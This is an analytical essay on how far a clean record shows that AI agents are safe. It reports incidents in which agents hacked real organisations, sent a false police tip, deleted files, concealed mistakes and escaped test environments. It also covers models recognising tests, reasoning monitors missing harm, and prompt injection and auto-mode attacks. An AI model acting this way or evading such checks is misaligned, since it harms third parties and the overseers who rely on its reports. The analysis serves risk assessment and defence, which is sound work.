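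Luck played a part in noticing the failures in the July test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where agents with internet access acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, beginning on 25 July. AISI had not set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. Staff found out on 28 July, when the institute's general security monitoring picked up unusual data that one agent was sending from a test machine, and they found the other cases by reviewing all the runs. The behaviour was not rare: Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of 43 with its model Mythos 5. AISI had run tests with open internet access before, and it is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Until that audit is finished, the lack of reports from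 those tests is only weak evidence that the agents behaved well.

Anthropic's first search for past incidents missed one. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, came across transcripts that the search had left out, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

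This makes Anthropic's silence about further severe incidents more informative than it was in July. How much more depends on what share of incidents the wider scan would miss. The only direct check on that is that the scan found the four incidents staff already knew about. A scan that missed 53% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The searchers also knew what those four looked like, so an incident of a different kind could be harder to find.

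Automatic monitors can fail in the same way as people. Anthropic replayed its three main incidents to new monitors, and those that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the most serious incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so the monitors judged that it was doing no real harm. Written reasoning may also be becoming less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own tests of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the reasoning can reveal about it. If detection gets worse from one model to the next, a year without reported failures is weaker evidence of low risk for the new model than for the old one.

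The absence of complaints is much better evidence that an AI model has not deleted users' files than that it has not leaked them. Users notice at once when their files are gone, and they know which program was running, but they see no difference when their files have been copied. In July, several developers complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission, and the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) recorded the case in a public incident monitor.

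The same limit affects OpenAI's searches of old ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI has AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then check whether the model did something wrong. This finds misbehaviour that annoyed the user, but it is unlikely to find cases where the user left happy because they never learned what had happened. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, saw a similar gap in OpenAI's reports of models that got out of their restricted test environments. Most of those models got out to announce that they had finished their work. If others got out for a different reason, they may not have announced it.

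### Tracing, disclosing and recording

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that on the night of 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it wrote as someone who remembered seeing a person matching the description near the scene. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, nine days after that. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

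The police had the tip in their records the whole time, but it went to spam and no detective saw it. The spam filter prevented the harm, but it also removed the best chance that someone in Philadelphia would ask who had sent the tip. Even a detective who asked would have had little reason to suspect a language model. Only Anthropic could easily trace the message, so the chance of detection depended almost entirely on how soon Anthropic looked.

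The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), some involving government websites. The company said the cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world impact. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), it also turned off internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That was a sensible precaution, but it also means Anthropic could not yet confirm that its monitoring was reliable.

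Disclosing a failure is a separate decision, and companies have chosen differently in different cases. When OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI told the public a day after it began working with Hugging Face on the breach. It did not disclose that its agents had also left thousands of posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says that outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts and published a report in September. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

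Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had regarded the wiki episode as similar to misbehaviour it had already described, and that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such things. The explanation is plausible, but anyone who counted OpenAI's disclosures in August would have counted only what OpenAI thought was new, not everything that had happened.

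OpenAI published a voluntary standard for disclosing safety incidents on 16 September, together with six reports of models that had, among other things, concealed mistakes, invented data and put files on the public internet without asking. Under the standard, as described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a case. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, but complex cases may take longer. These targets would shorten a delay like the nine days between Anthropic's discovery of the false tip and its call to the police, but not the 72 days before anyone noticed the tip.

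The six reports may themselves contain a delay of this kind. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed the behaviour in the last six months, which would mean since mid-March, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October. Both could be right if OpenAI found the October incident much later.

Someone also has to collect the failures that companies disclose. METR had an AI agent search public documents for incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, and included every one that the documents described in enough detail. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 from this search. Twenty-one came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Other companies' agents presumably misbehave too, so a buyer who compared companies by counting entries would penalize the two that publish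 the most.

An incident can also be reported but misclassified. In July Anthropic described its three hacking incidents as closer to operational failures, because someone had misconfigured the exercises and the models had written that they thought the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew part of that explanation because it had concluded that the models ignored or misread good evidence that the targets were real. Someone listing cases of model misbehavior in August could reasonably have left out all three incidents.

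### How many reports go missing

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reporting of side effects for decades. To measure how incomplete it is, researchers look for side effects in a group of patients, for example by reading hospital records, and then check how many were reported. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of this kind. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. Among studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

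If each failure has only a 6% chance of being reported, twenty failures would produce 1.2 reports on average, with a 30% chance of none. A judge who thought it 50% likely that these failures had occurred would lower that to 23% after seeing no reports. Regulators can still find dangerous drugs because so many people take them. If a drug caused 1,000 reactions, doctors would send in about 60 reports at the same 6% rate. A large deployment can make up for poor detection in the same way, as long as the failures don't all stay hidden for the same reason.

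Nobody has a comparable figure for AI agents, and it could plausibly be higher or lower. Doctors have an established reporting scheme and patients who can describe their symptoms, while the victim of a leak may have nothing to describe. But an agent's owner can keep a log of everything the agent did and search it again years later with better tools, whereas a doctor can't re-examine every patient of the past year. Anthropic found its January incident by searching logs again in this way.

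The owner can also measure part of the detection probability directly by staging harmless failures. Suppose a company plants 40 fake leaks over a few months without warning its staff, and the staff report four. Their detection probability for leaks like those is about 10%, so a quarter with no reports is weak evidence that no leaks occurred. The probability for real leaks could be lower, because the company can stage only the kinds of leaks it has thought of.

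### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The term covers death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, or by tampering with or theft of its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.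 New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, starting in January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its code of practice gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies have begun to add such duties to their own procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has a section on detecting critical safety incidents, investigating them and reporting them externally.

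As worded, the Californian law probably did not require Anthropic to report the false police tip, because the tip injured nobody and was far from catastrophic. The law would usually not cover an agent leaking a customer's passwords either. European data-protection law covers some of these leaks, because it requires companies to report most breaches of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours, whatever the cause.

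All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. The reports go to officials, and California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, so someone judging the risk from outside still can't conclude from a lack of published incidents that the companies reported none.

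### Failures that have had no occasion to happen

Perfect detection doesn't help if the system has never been in the conditions that make it fail. λ is then zero for dangerous and safe systems alike, so the likelihood ratio of seeing no reported failures is exactly 1. For example, the controller that shuts down after 248.6 days of continuous operation will never reach that point if its owners restart it every month.

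Anthropic's four hacking incidents all began with a setup mistake in which the model was told it had no internet access when it did. Before release, Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules, and its audits had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. When the company later built a test like this, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

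OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained to work on a single task for a long time revealed new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI suspended access and built new tests based on what it had seen. The old tests were presumably accurate for short tasks, but a model that keeps working on a task has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

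The conditions that reveal a failure can be ordinary. According to ABC News, before Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip, Anthropic had forbidden it to open or use accounts, buy anything, give out personal details or send anything destructive. The instructions did not mention submitting forms. Any number of pages without a form would have produced a clean record but no information about what the model would do with one. Anyone judging the risk should therefore ask for a list of the conditions the record covers and look for others that real use will add.

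### Systems that recognise a test

For several years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. The emission controls worked fully during the tests but much less on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars passed every official test, and repeating those tests could not have revealed the problem. Researchers found it by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

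Language models can also often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

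If a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, then 1,000 tests without a failure provide only as much evidence as 100, and the upper limit on its failure rate elsewhere rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence about that rate. But a model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, just as a driver who notices a speed camera may already have been driving at the legal speed.

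Recognizing a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic put two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, through a simulated version of the incident with Mythos 5. They took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that attacks a fake company because it recognizes the company is fake may pose no danger to a real one. Anthropic is therefore cautious about drawing either good or bad conclusions about real-world behavior from these results.

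Testers can find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by changing the clues it sees. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points partway through its incident, with edits that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model more often acknowledged that it might cause real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous, and then it stopped. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company it knew to be real, did this much less often after Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Neither model fits the simple theory that models behave well whenever they suspect a test and badly otherwise.

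### Disasters that leave nobody to report them

The last way for a danger to stay silent is for the failure to kill everyone who could have reported it. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this makes people underestimate the risk of extinction. ("Anthropic" comes from the Greek word for a human being, and the term has nothing to do with the company.)

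Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 50% chance of a huge asteroid impact over some long period. Such an impact kills all intelligent life 90% of the time. About 500 planets are hit, and 450 of those lose their inhabitants. Of the 550 planets that still have anyone to study the past, only 50 show signs of an impact. Astronomers on those planets would find an impact in 9% of histories, although the true chance was 50%. In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance that it kills everyone, the share of surviving worlds with such a disaster in their past is

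P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

The deadlier the disaster, the more the survivors' history understates it. If Q is 1, every history is clean, however common the disaster is.

Everyone accepts this arithmetic, but people disagree about what a survivor should conclude from it. Suppose the yearly chance that nuclear war wipes out humanity is either 5% or 0.1%, and a judge starts at even odds between the two. The chance of surviving 75 years is about 2% on the first theory and 93% on the second. By the ordinary use of Bayes' rule, a judge who is alive after 75 years should lower the probability of the 5% theory from 50% to about 2%. A believer in the shadow would leave it at 50% because only survivors can look at the record, which is also Tegmark and Bostrom's point about the collider. The believer divides each theory's probability of a clean record by its probability of survival. Both results are 1, so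 the record doesn't change the odds.

Critics think the division is a mistake. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Christopher King, in a 2023 LessWrong essay, called the shadow "reflectively inconsistent". Before the 75 years begin, a person should plan to believe in the lower risk if they survive, but accepting the shadow would mean abandoning this plan even though nothing unexpected had happened. Jessica Taylor argued the same year that the shadow also fails if people reason as though they were picked at random from all observers, a rule that some had thought supported it.

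The critics have the better case about nuclear war, because people were alive before the danger began and could have made such a plan. The question is harder for disasters that would have prevented humans from evolving, because nobody was there beforehand to plan anything, and philosophers still disagree about whether one's own existence is evidence. People can partly avoid this dispute by using records that don't depend on their survival. The Moon's craters are one such record, because the Moon passes through the same part of space as the Earth and its craters would be there even if humans had never evolved.

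Even if the argument is right, it applies only to failures that would leave no one to observe them. It is not a reason to discount a record that shows no leaked passwords or false police tips, because people would still be around after those failures and could search the logs for them.

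## Whether past attack rates will hold

Even a complete record of past failures covers only the period in which someone kept it. Such a record is often enough to predict accidents. Rain falls on a roof regardless of which tiles are loose, so a roof that leaked in one storm out of fifty last year will probably leak about as often this year. But a burglar looks for the loosest window and can come back every night after finding it, so break-ins can become much more frequent than they were in the past.

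Suppose an AI agent handles 1,000 kinds of request, and one kind makes it leak a password every time. If all kinds are equally common, the agent leaks on average once in 1,000 requests. An attacker who has found that kind of request sends nothing else, so the agent leaks every time, although nobody has changed it. The old rate depended on the mix of requests, which the attacker now chooses.

Finding the bad request takes some searching. If one new idea in a hundred works, an attacker who tries 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. An adaptive attacker, who studies a defence and changes the attack until it works, may need far fewer tries, because they can get hints from a failure about what to change. Fiu didn't reply to most people who wrote to it, so they got no such hints. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 4.6, the attack success rate was more than four times as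 high with 200 attempts as with one. Once somebody publishes a working method, others can use it without searching.

An attack rate can stay near zero for years and then jump within weeks. Whether it jumps depends largely on whether anyone has a reason to attack, and for most flaws nobody seems to have one.

### How many known flaws attackers use

Software makers and researchers list newly found flaws in a public catalogue called CVE, and the security company VulnCheck tracks which of them attackers have used. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws whose first known attack came to light in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the flaws published in that period. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

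The 1.4% figure is only a rough estimate of the chance that attackers will ever use a given flaw, because many of the 495 date from earlier years and attackers may not use some of the 2026 flaws until 2027 or later. If the same number of flaws were published every year, the two figures would roughly agree. But the number of published flaws rose 45% from the previous half-year and the number of newly attacked ones only 10%, so 1.4% may be too low for the latest batch. CIO Dive, writing about VulnCheck's report on 2025, put the share of flaws attacked that year below 1%.

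On any of these figures, a judge who knows only that a flaw is in the catalogue should consider an attack on it very unlikely. But at a rate of 1.4%, a company whose software contains 200 such flaws should expect attackers to use two or three of them somewhere. If the flaws are typical and independent, the chance that attackers use none of them is about 6%.

Attackers who use a flaw often do so quickly. Of the flaws newly attacked in the first half of 2026, 23.43% had come under attack on or before the day of publication, so defenders had no period without attacks to learn from. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* gives 23.6% for 2024 and 28.96% for 2025, so the share shows no steady trend. The median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Attackers may have become faster, but a surge of new flaws would also lower the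 median by making the average flaw in the catalogue younger. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025.

AI models began finding many flaws in 2026, and many people expected a wave of attacks to follow. Garrity could attribute 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws with AI. Of these, 126 had reached the catalogue and attackers had used one. Garrity concludes that the danger has been overhyped relative to the evidence so far. But that evidence is recent. Anthropic announced the project in April, and half of the flaws that attackers eventually use go unused for more than 80 days.

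### Attacks have to pay

Two billion internet users can't each have a determined attacker, because there are far fewer attackers than users. So although people who work in security often assume that a system is only as strong as its weakest point, because a determined attacker will find it, this can't be true for everyone at once. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley, tries to explain why most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year. They argue that someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average across all of them. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

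Suppose it costs $5 to find out a dog's name, and in one case out of 10,000 the name opens an account with $2,000 in it. The expected gain is 20 cents a person, so an attacker who tried a million people would spend $5 million to steal $200,000. Nobody would do it, and the banks' clean record could last for decades. Then new software cuts the cost to 10 cents. The same attack now makes a profit of $100,000, even though the banks' security is no weaker and customers have kept the same passwords. Nobody could have foreseen this from the clean record alone, because the record would have looked the same if the attack had cost 25 cents, which is still more than the expected gain.

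Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates attacks that take hardly any more effort as the number of victims grows, such as sending the same fraudulent email to ten million people, from attacks that take effort for each victim, such as spending a week studying one company's accounts department. The second kind of attacker can reach far fewer victims, so they need victims who are much more valuable than average and must be able to tell who those are. Ordinary people are therefore mostly safe from targeted attackers, even if their passwords are poor.

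AI agents could remove some of that protection by doing the work on each victim cheaply. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reports a case in which Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models ran the attacks for about $25 a target, according to figures from the security company Gambit. If one target in a hundred yields anything, an attacker who pays $25 a target breaks even when a success is worth $2,500. If the same work took a human expert several days and cost $2,500 a target, a success would have to be worth $250,000. For many small businesses, the value of a successful attack lies between those two figures, so not having interested skilled attackers in the past gives them little assurance once the price has fallen.

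### SQL injection and Spectre

The economic account also helps to explain why two famous flaws had such different histories after they became public.

Many websites build database commands from whatever a visitor types. In SQL injection, an attacker types something that the database treats as part of the command. A hacker called Rain Forest Puppy described the technique in the magazine Phrack in December 1998. Almost ten years later, in May 2008, IBM's security researchers were seeing 5,000 such attacks a day. By the summer of 2009 they were seeing 600,000 a day, according to eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009). Criminals had acquired tools that tried the attack on any vulnerable website they could find, and they used the hijacked sites to send visitors to malicious software. The security field's Pwnie Awards cited reports that one year's wave of automated attacks had compromised more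 than half a million websites.

A forecaster in May 2008 had more than nine years of history to work from, but would have underestimated the following summer's attack rate by a factor of 120 if they had assumed the current rate would hold. The number of flaws can't explain the rise, because IBM found fewer SQL injection flaws in the first half of 2009 than before. A good defence was also available. Horner and Hyslip, in *SQL Injection*, call the countermeasures relatively simple. They were writing more than seventeen years after the Phrack article, when successful attacks were still costing companies up to $196,000 each.

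Spectre, the processor flaw that exposed a gap in the assumptions of the seL4 proof, became public in January 2018. Researchers warned that it affected billions of devices. About three years later, SecurityWeek reported that exploits for it had appeared on VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files. Some experts thought this could increase the risk, while others saw no reason for concern. Four years after the disclosure, Kaspersky still thought criminals unlikely to use most of the attacks that researchers had demonstrated (*Spectre vulnerability*, 2022).

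A criminal can try SQL injection on a website remotely and use a tool to repeat it on thousands of sites overnight. An attacker who wants to use Spectre first needs access to the victim's machine, and someone with that access usually has easier ways to steal. Processor and software makers have also released patches for Spectre. But a Spectre attack leaves little trace, so a lack of known attacks is weaker evidence that none have happened than it would be for SQL injection, since the owner of a hijacked website usually finds out.

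Prompt injection has more in common with SQL injection. In both, a system treats a stranger's text as a command, and anyone who can publish a web page or send an email can try it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but current language models read everything as one stream. The attacker's profit is harder to predict. Criminals could already profit from a hijacked website in 2008, but a hijacked AI agent was worth little until agents could spend money or reach valuable data.

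### Prompt injection on the open web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google first searched for typical phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Most of these first matches were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Google then used its model Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage was out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

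Most of the real injections were pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, attempts to get a business recommended, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One sent agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few tried to steal data or delete the files on a user's machine, but most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

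The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts. Chance could easily explain a rise from 25 cases to 33, but not one from 2,500 to 3,300, unless a handful of websites produced most of the increase.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this last possibility is real. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. But the pages belonged to only 285 sites, and in four cases out of five the site's own operator had put the injection there. One template, which tells the AI to write a story, accounted for 1,463 injections on two sites. The number of sites is therefore a better guide to how many people are placing injections than the number of pages.

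Two more sources brought the collection to 15,387 injections. Many were defensive, such as orders not to copy personal information or tricks to make an AI visitor reveal itself. Only 13, on ten pages, were attempts to extract data, and nine of those targeted only the model's own instructions.

Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the injected pages, giving them each page in four formats. Small models followed the injection in up to 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text. Closed commercial models followed it in 0.6% of runs overall. In six runs, a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

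These figures allow a rough estimate of the risk. Suppose a million agents each read 100 randomly chosen web pages a day, or 36.5 billion pages a year in total. If ten in every 1.2 billion pages contain an attempt to extract data, the agents would encounter about 300 attempts a year. If the agents obey 0.6% of them, about two a year would succeed, which is a very small risk across a million agents.

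Attackers can make every number in that calculation unreliable. Agents don't read pages at random, and a criminal can push a page up the search results so that agents find it. Both scans started from known phrases, so they would miss carefully worded injections more often than crude ones. A website can also show its injection only to AI agents and send the archive a harmless page. Khodayari and colleagues call their counts lower bounds for reasons like these. Agents also read strangers' messages in email and on social media, but neither scan covers email, and the archive leaves out most social media.

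By July, criminals had started to use the technique to make money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler, both using websites that the attackers had pushed up the search results. One site posed as software documentation and contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key. The other imitated a cryptocurrency service and contained instructions for agents to rank it as the genuine one. Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 different models, and four of them made the payment. Mascellino names no victims outside these tests.

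In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. A few $3 frauds are a minor nuisance, but SQL injection became a mass problem when criminals automated it. Google expects prompt injections to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and AI is making attacks cheaper. The low counts from early 2026 neither contradict nor confirm this economic forecast. Someone who predicted on similar grounds in 2018 that Spectre would become a mass problem would have been wrong for years.

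### The auto mode test and the attack that followed

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) reports one of the better clean records for an AI agent. In a test of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three Claude models while auto mode's classifier vetted their actions. The upper limit on the success rate is 0.4% per attempt or, more cautiously, about 4% per scenario.

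Trajectory Labs, the outside firm that ran the test, kept the 72 scenarios from Anthropic, so the company couldn't prepare for them. The attacks were also strong enough to succeed 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in a comparable mode.

But the firm had tuned its attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't among those tested, and OpenAI's model faced the same unfamiliar attacks. The result therefore shows how well attacks on one model carry over to others, not what would happen if somebody spent a month practising on Opus 5 in auto mode, as any paying customer can.

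The test also provides little evidence of how much auto mode itself helps. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. That would be two successes in 2,160 attempts, if the average covers the same three models. Even if the classifier had no effect, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing no successes in another 2,160 attempts.

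Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that had got through, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic points out that Apollo designed these attacks to find the classifier's weak points, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use. The figure matters because an attack that works without persuading the model of anything only has to get past the classifier. An ordinary prompt injection has to persuade the model as well, and few attacks manage both.

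The next day, Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. He also said he wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could protect against an attack through a malicious software package.

The three versions of the attack on auto mode that Rehberger published on 26 August succeeded against Opus 5 in three of five, three of five and four of five runs. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports these counts and repeats Rehberger's warning that the samples are small. At 95% confidence, three successes in five are compatible with a true rate from 15% to 95%, and four in five with a rate from 28% to 99%. Pooling all fifteen runs narrows the range to between 38% and 88%, but pooling is valid only if the three versions were about equally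 effective.

Even the bottom of the widest range is well above the 4% limit from the earlier test, but the two tests measured different things. The 4% limit applies to scenarios like those Trajectory Labs wrote. Rehberger searched for an attack that worked and then measured how often it did, so his figure leaves out the ideas he discarded. It is a poor estimate of how often a random attempt succeeds, but a better guide to the risk a user faces from someone who has read his article.

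Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability. According to Crosley, the company considers auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and thinks nobody should expect it to catch a determined attack built from steps that each look harmless. In the company's view, he reports, the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network connections. The August announcement had said that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, but Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic had written that the company should have called it "defeating the lethal trifecta".

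Rehberger found the zero and the disclaimer hard to reconcile. Crosley thinks the disclaimer is honest and that Anthropic should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product. That seems right, since the zero was measured on 72 scenarios. In September Anthropic released a version that approves fewer kinds of action automatically, but it did not say whether this would have stopped Rehberger. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps, which gives attackers many more people to target.

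The dispute over whether this was prompt injection affects how to count it. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, ended up calling it a "confused environment attack" because the model had obeyed no hidden instruction. The attack ends the record of 720 attempts without a failure if "failure" means that a stranger takes control of the agent and can steal its user's data, but not if it means that the model obeys a hidden instruction.

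The second definition suits almost everyone deciding whether to use the product, because a stolen password does the same harm however the thief got it. The first is useful to engineers, who need to know which defence failed. In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected the intrusion and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the command. A count of obeyed injections would not include that failure either.

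### Changes that make an old rate unusable

An attack rate is a reasonable guide to next year if attackers will face about the same costs, obstacles and rewards as they did while the record was growing. If one of these has changed a great deal, the judge should count exposure only from the date of the change, and rely more on an argument about how the attack works until the new record is long enough. The change may have lowered the rate, as when a company installs a more resistant model, but an owner who wants credit for that needs evidence just as much as a critic who claims the rate has risen. Four questions cover most of the changes that raise it:

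- Has the system gained new capabilities? An assistant that could only summarise email had no way to send a secret to a stranger, so its clean record is no guide to a version that can write replies. More capable agents may also get round their own restrictions. Crosley cites a September 2026 benchmark in which agents doing ordinary tasks evaded a monitor in up to 88% of cases when they had three tries.
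- Does it have more access? Every new source of text is another place for an attacker to write, and every new file or account is something else to steal. A coding agent that has worked for a year on its owner's files has no record with strangers' web pages.
- Have the targets become more valuable? The people who wrote to Fiu were competing for $1,000, so their failure is weak evidence about how hard somebody would try for a company's payroll. Garrity counted 28 flaws in AI products among those newly attacked in the first half of 2026. After breaking into one of these products, attackers collected stored passwords and keys.
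- Have attacks become cheaper? The cost can fall because someone publishes a working method, sells a tool that applies it automatically, or has an AI model do work that used to take a skilled person days. A judge can look for all three before the number of attacks starts to rise.

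## How to decide before the evidence is in

A company that uses an AI agent has to choose this year what the agent may do, usually before anyone can show whether the old attack rate still holds. Leaving the agent unchanged is also a choice. The company only needs to know whether the risk is large enough to justify a precaution, which rough estimates can often show.

### A worked decision

In this invented example, a firm's email assistant reads mail from strangers, can read the passwords to customer records and can send replies, so a leak is possible. The assistant receives 200 hostile messages a year, and each leak would cost the firm $500,000. For $100,000 a year, the firm could isolate the assistant so completely that no email could make it send data out.

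The firm starts with the clean record from the hackmyclaw contest, which gives an upper limit of one leak in 2,000 hostile emails. The firm gets 200 such emails a year, so it expects at most 200/2,000 = 0.1 leaks a year, or $50,000 in losses. Isolation costs twice that, so on this record alone it isn't worth buying.

That limit assumes that somebody would have noticed every leak. If the 6,000 emails had gone to the firm itself, and it would have noticed only half of any leaks, the limit would double to one in 1,000. The expected loss would then be $100,000, the same as the price of isolation.

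The limit also holds only if next year's attackers are no better than the contestants. Suppose the firm estimates a 10% chance that someone finds a working attack during the year and tries it on the firm five times. Each try succeeds 60% of the time, as in Rehberger's first test against auto mode. This adds 0.1 × 5 × 0.6 = 0.3 expected leaks, or $150,000. The total expected loss is now $200,000, and the firm should isolate the agent.

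Let q be the chance that the working attack arrives. The expected loss is $500,000 × (0.1 + 3q), which equals the price of isolation when q is 1/30, or about 3.3%. The firm can find a break-even point for each of its other figures in the same way, by changing one and keeping the rest:

| Figure | Firm's estimate | Isolation stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate for ordinary hostile emails | 1 in 2,000 | never, even at zero |
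| Chance that a working attack arrives | 10% | below 3.3% |
| Tries per attacker | 5 | below 1.7 |
| Success rate per try | 60% | below 20% |
| Cost of a leak | $500,000 | below $250,000 |

The new attack would justify isolation by itself, so the leak rate for ordinary hostile emails no longer matters. Collecting another 6,000 harmless emails would not change the firm's decision. An accountant can narrow down the cost of a leak, but the 10% chance that a working attack arrives is little better than a guess, and few people could tell 10% from 2% by intuition. That chance is therefore the number most worth measuring.

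The number of tries an attacker gets depends on whether the firm detects the leaks. An attacker who gets five tries will cause three leaks on average. If the firm would notice the first leak and shut the attacker out, the new attack would cause only about one leak, and the total expected loss would fall to about $99,500, just under the price of isolation. The firm can learn how fast its staff would react by staging a few harmless leaks.

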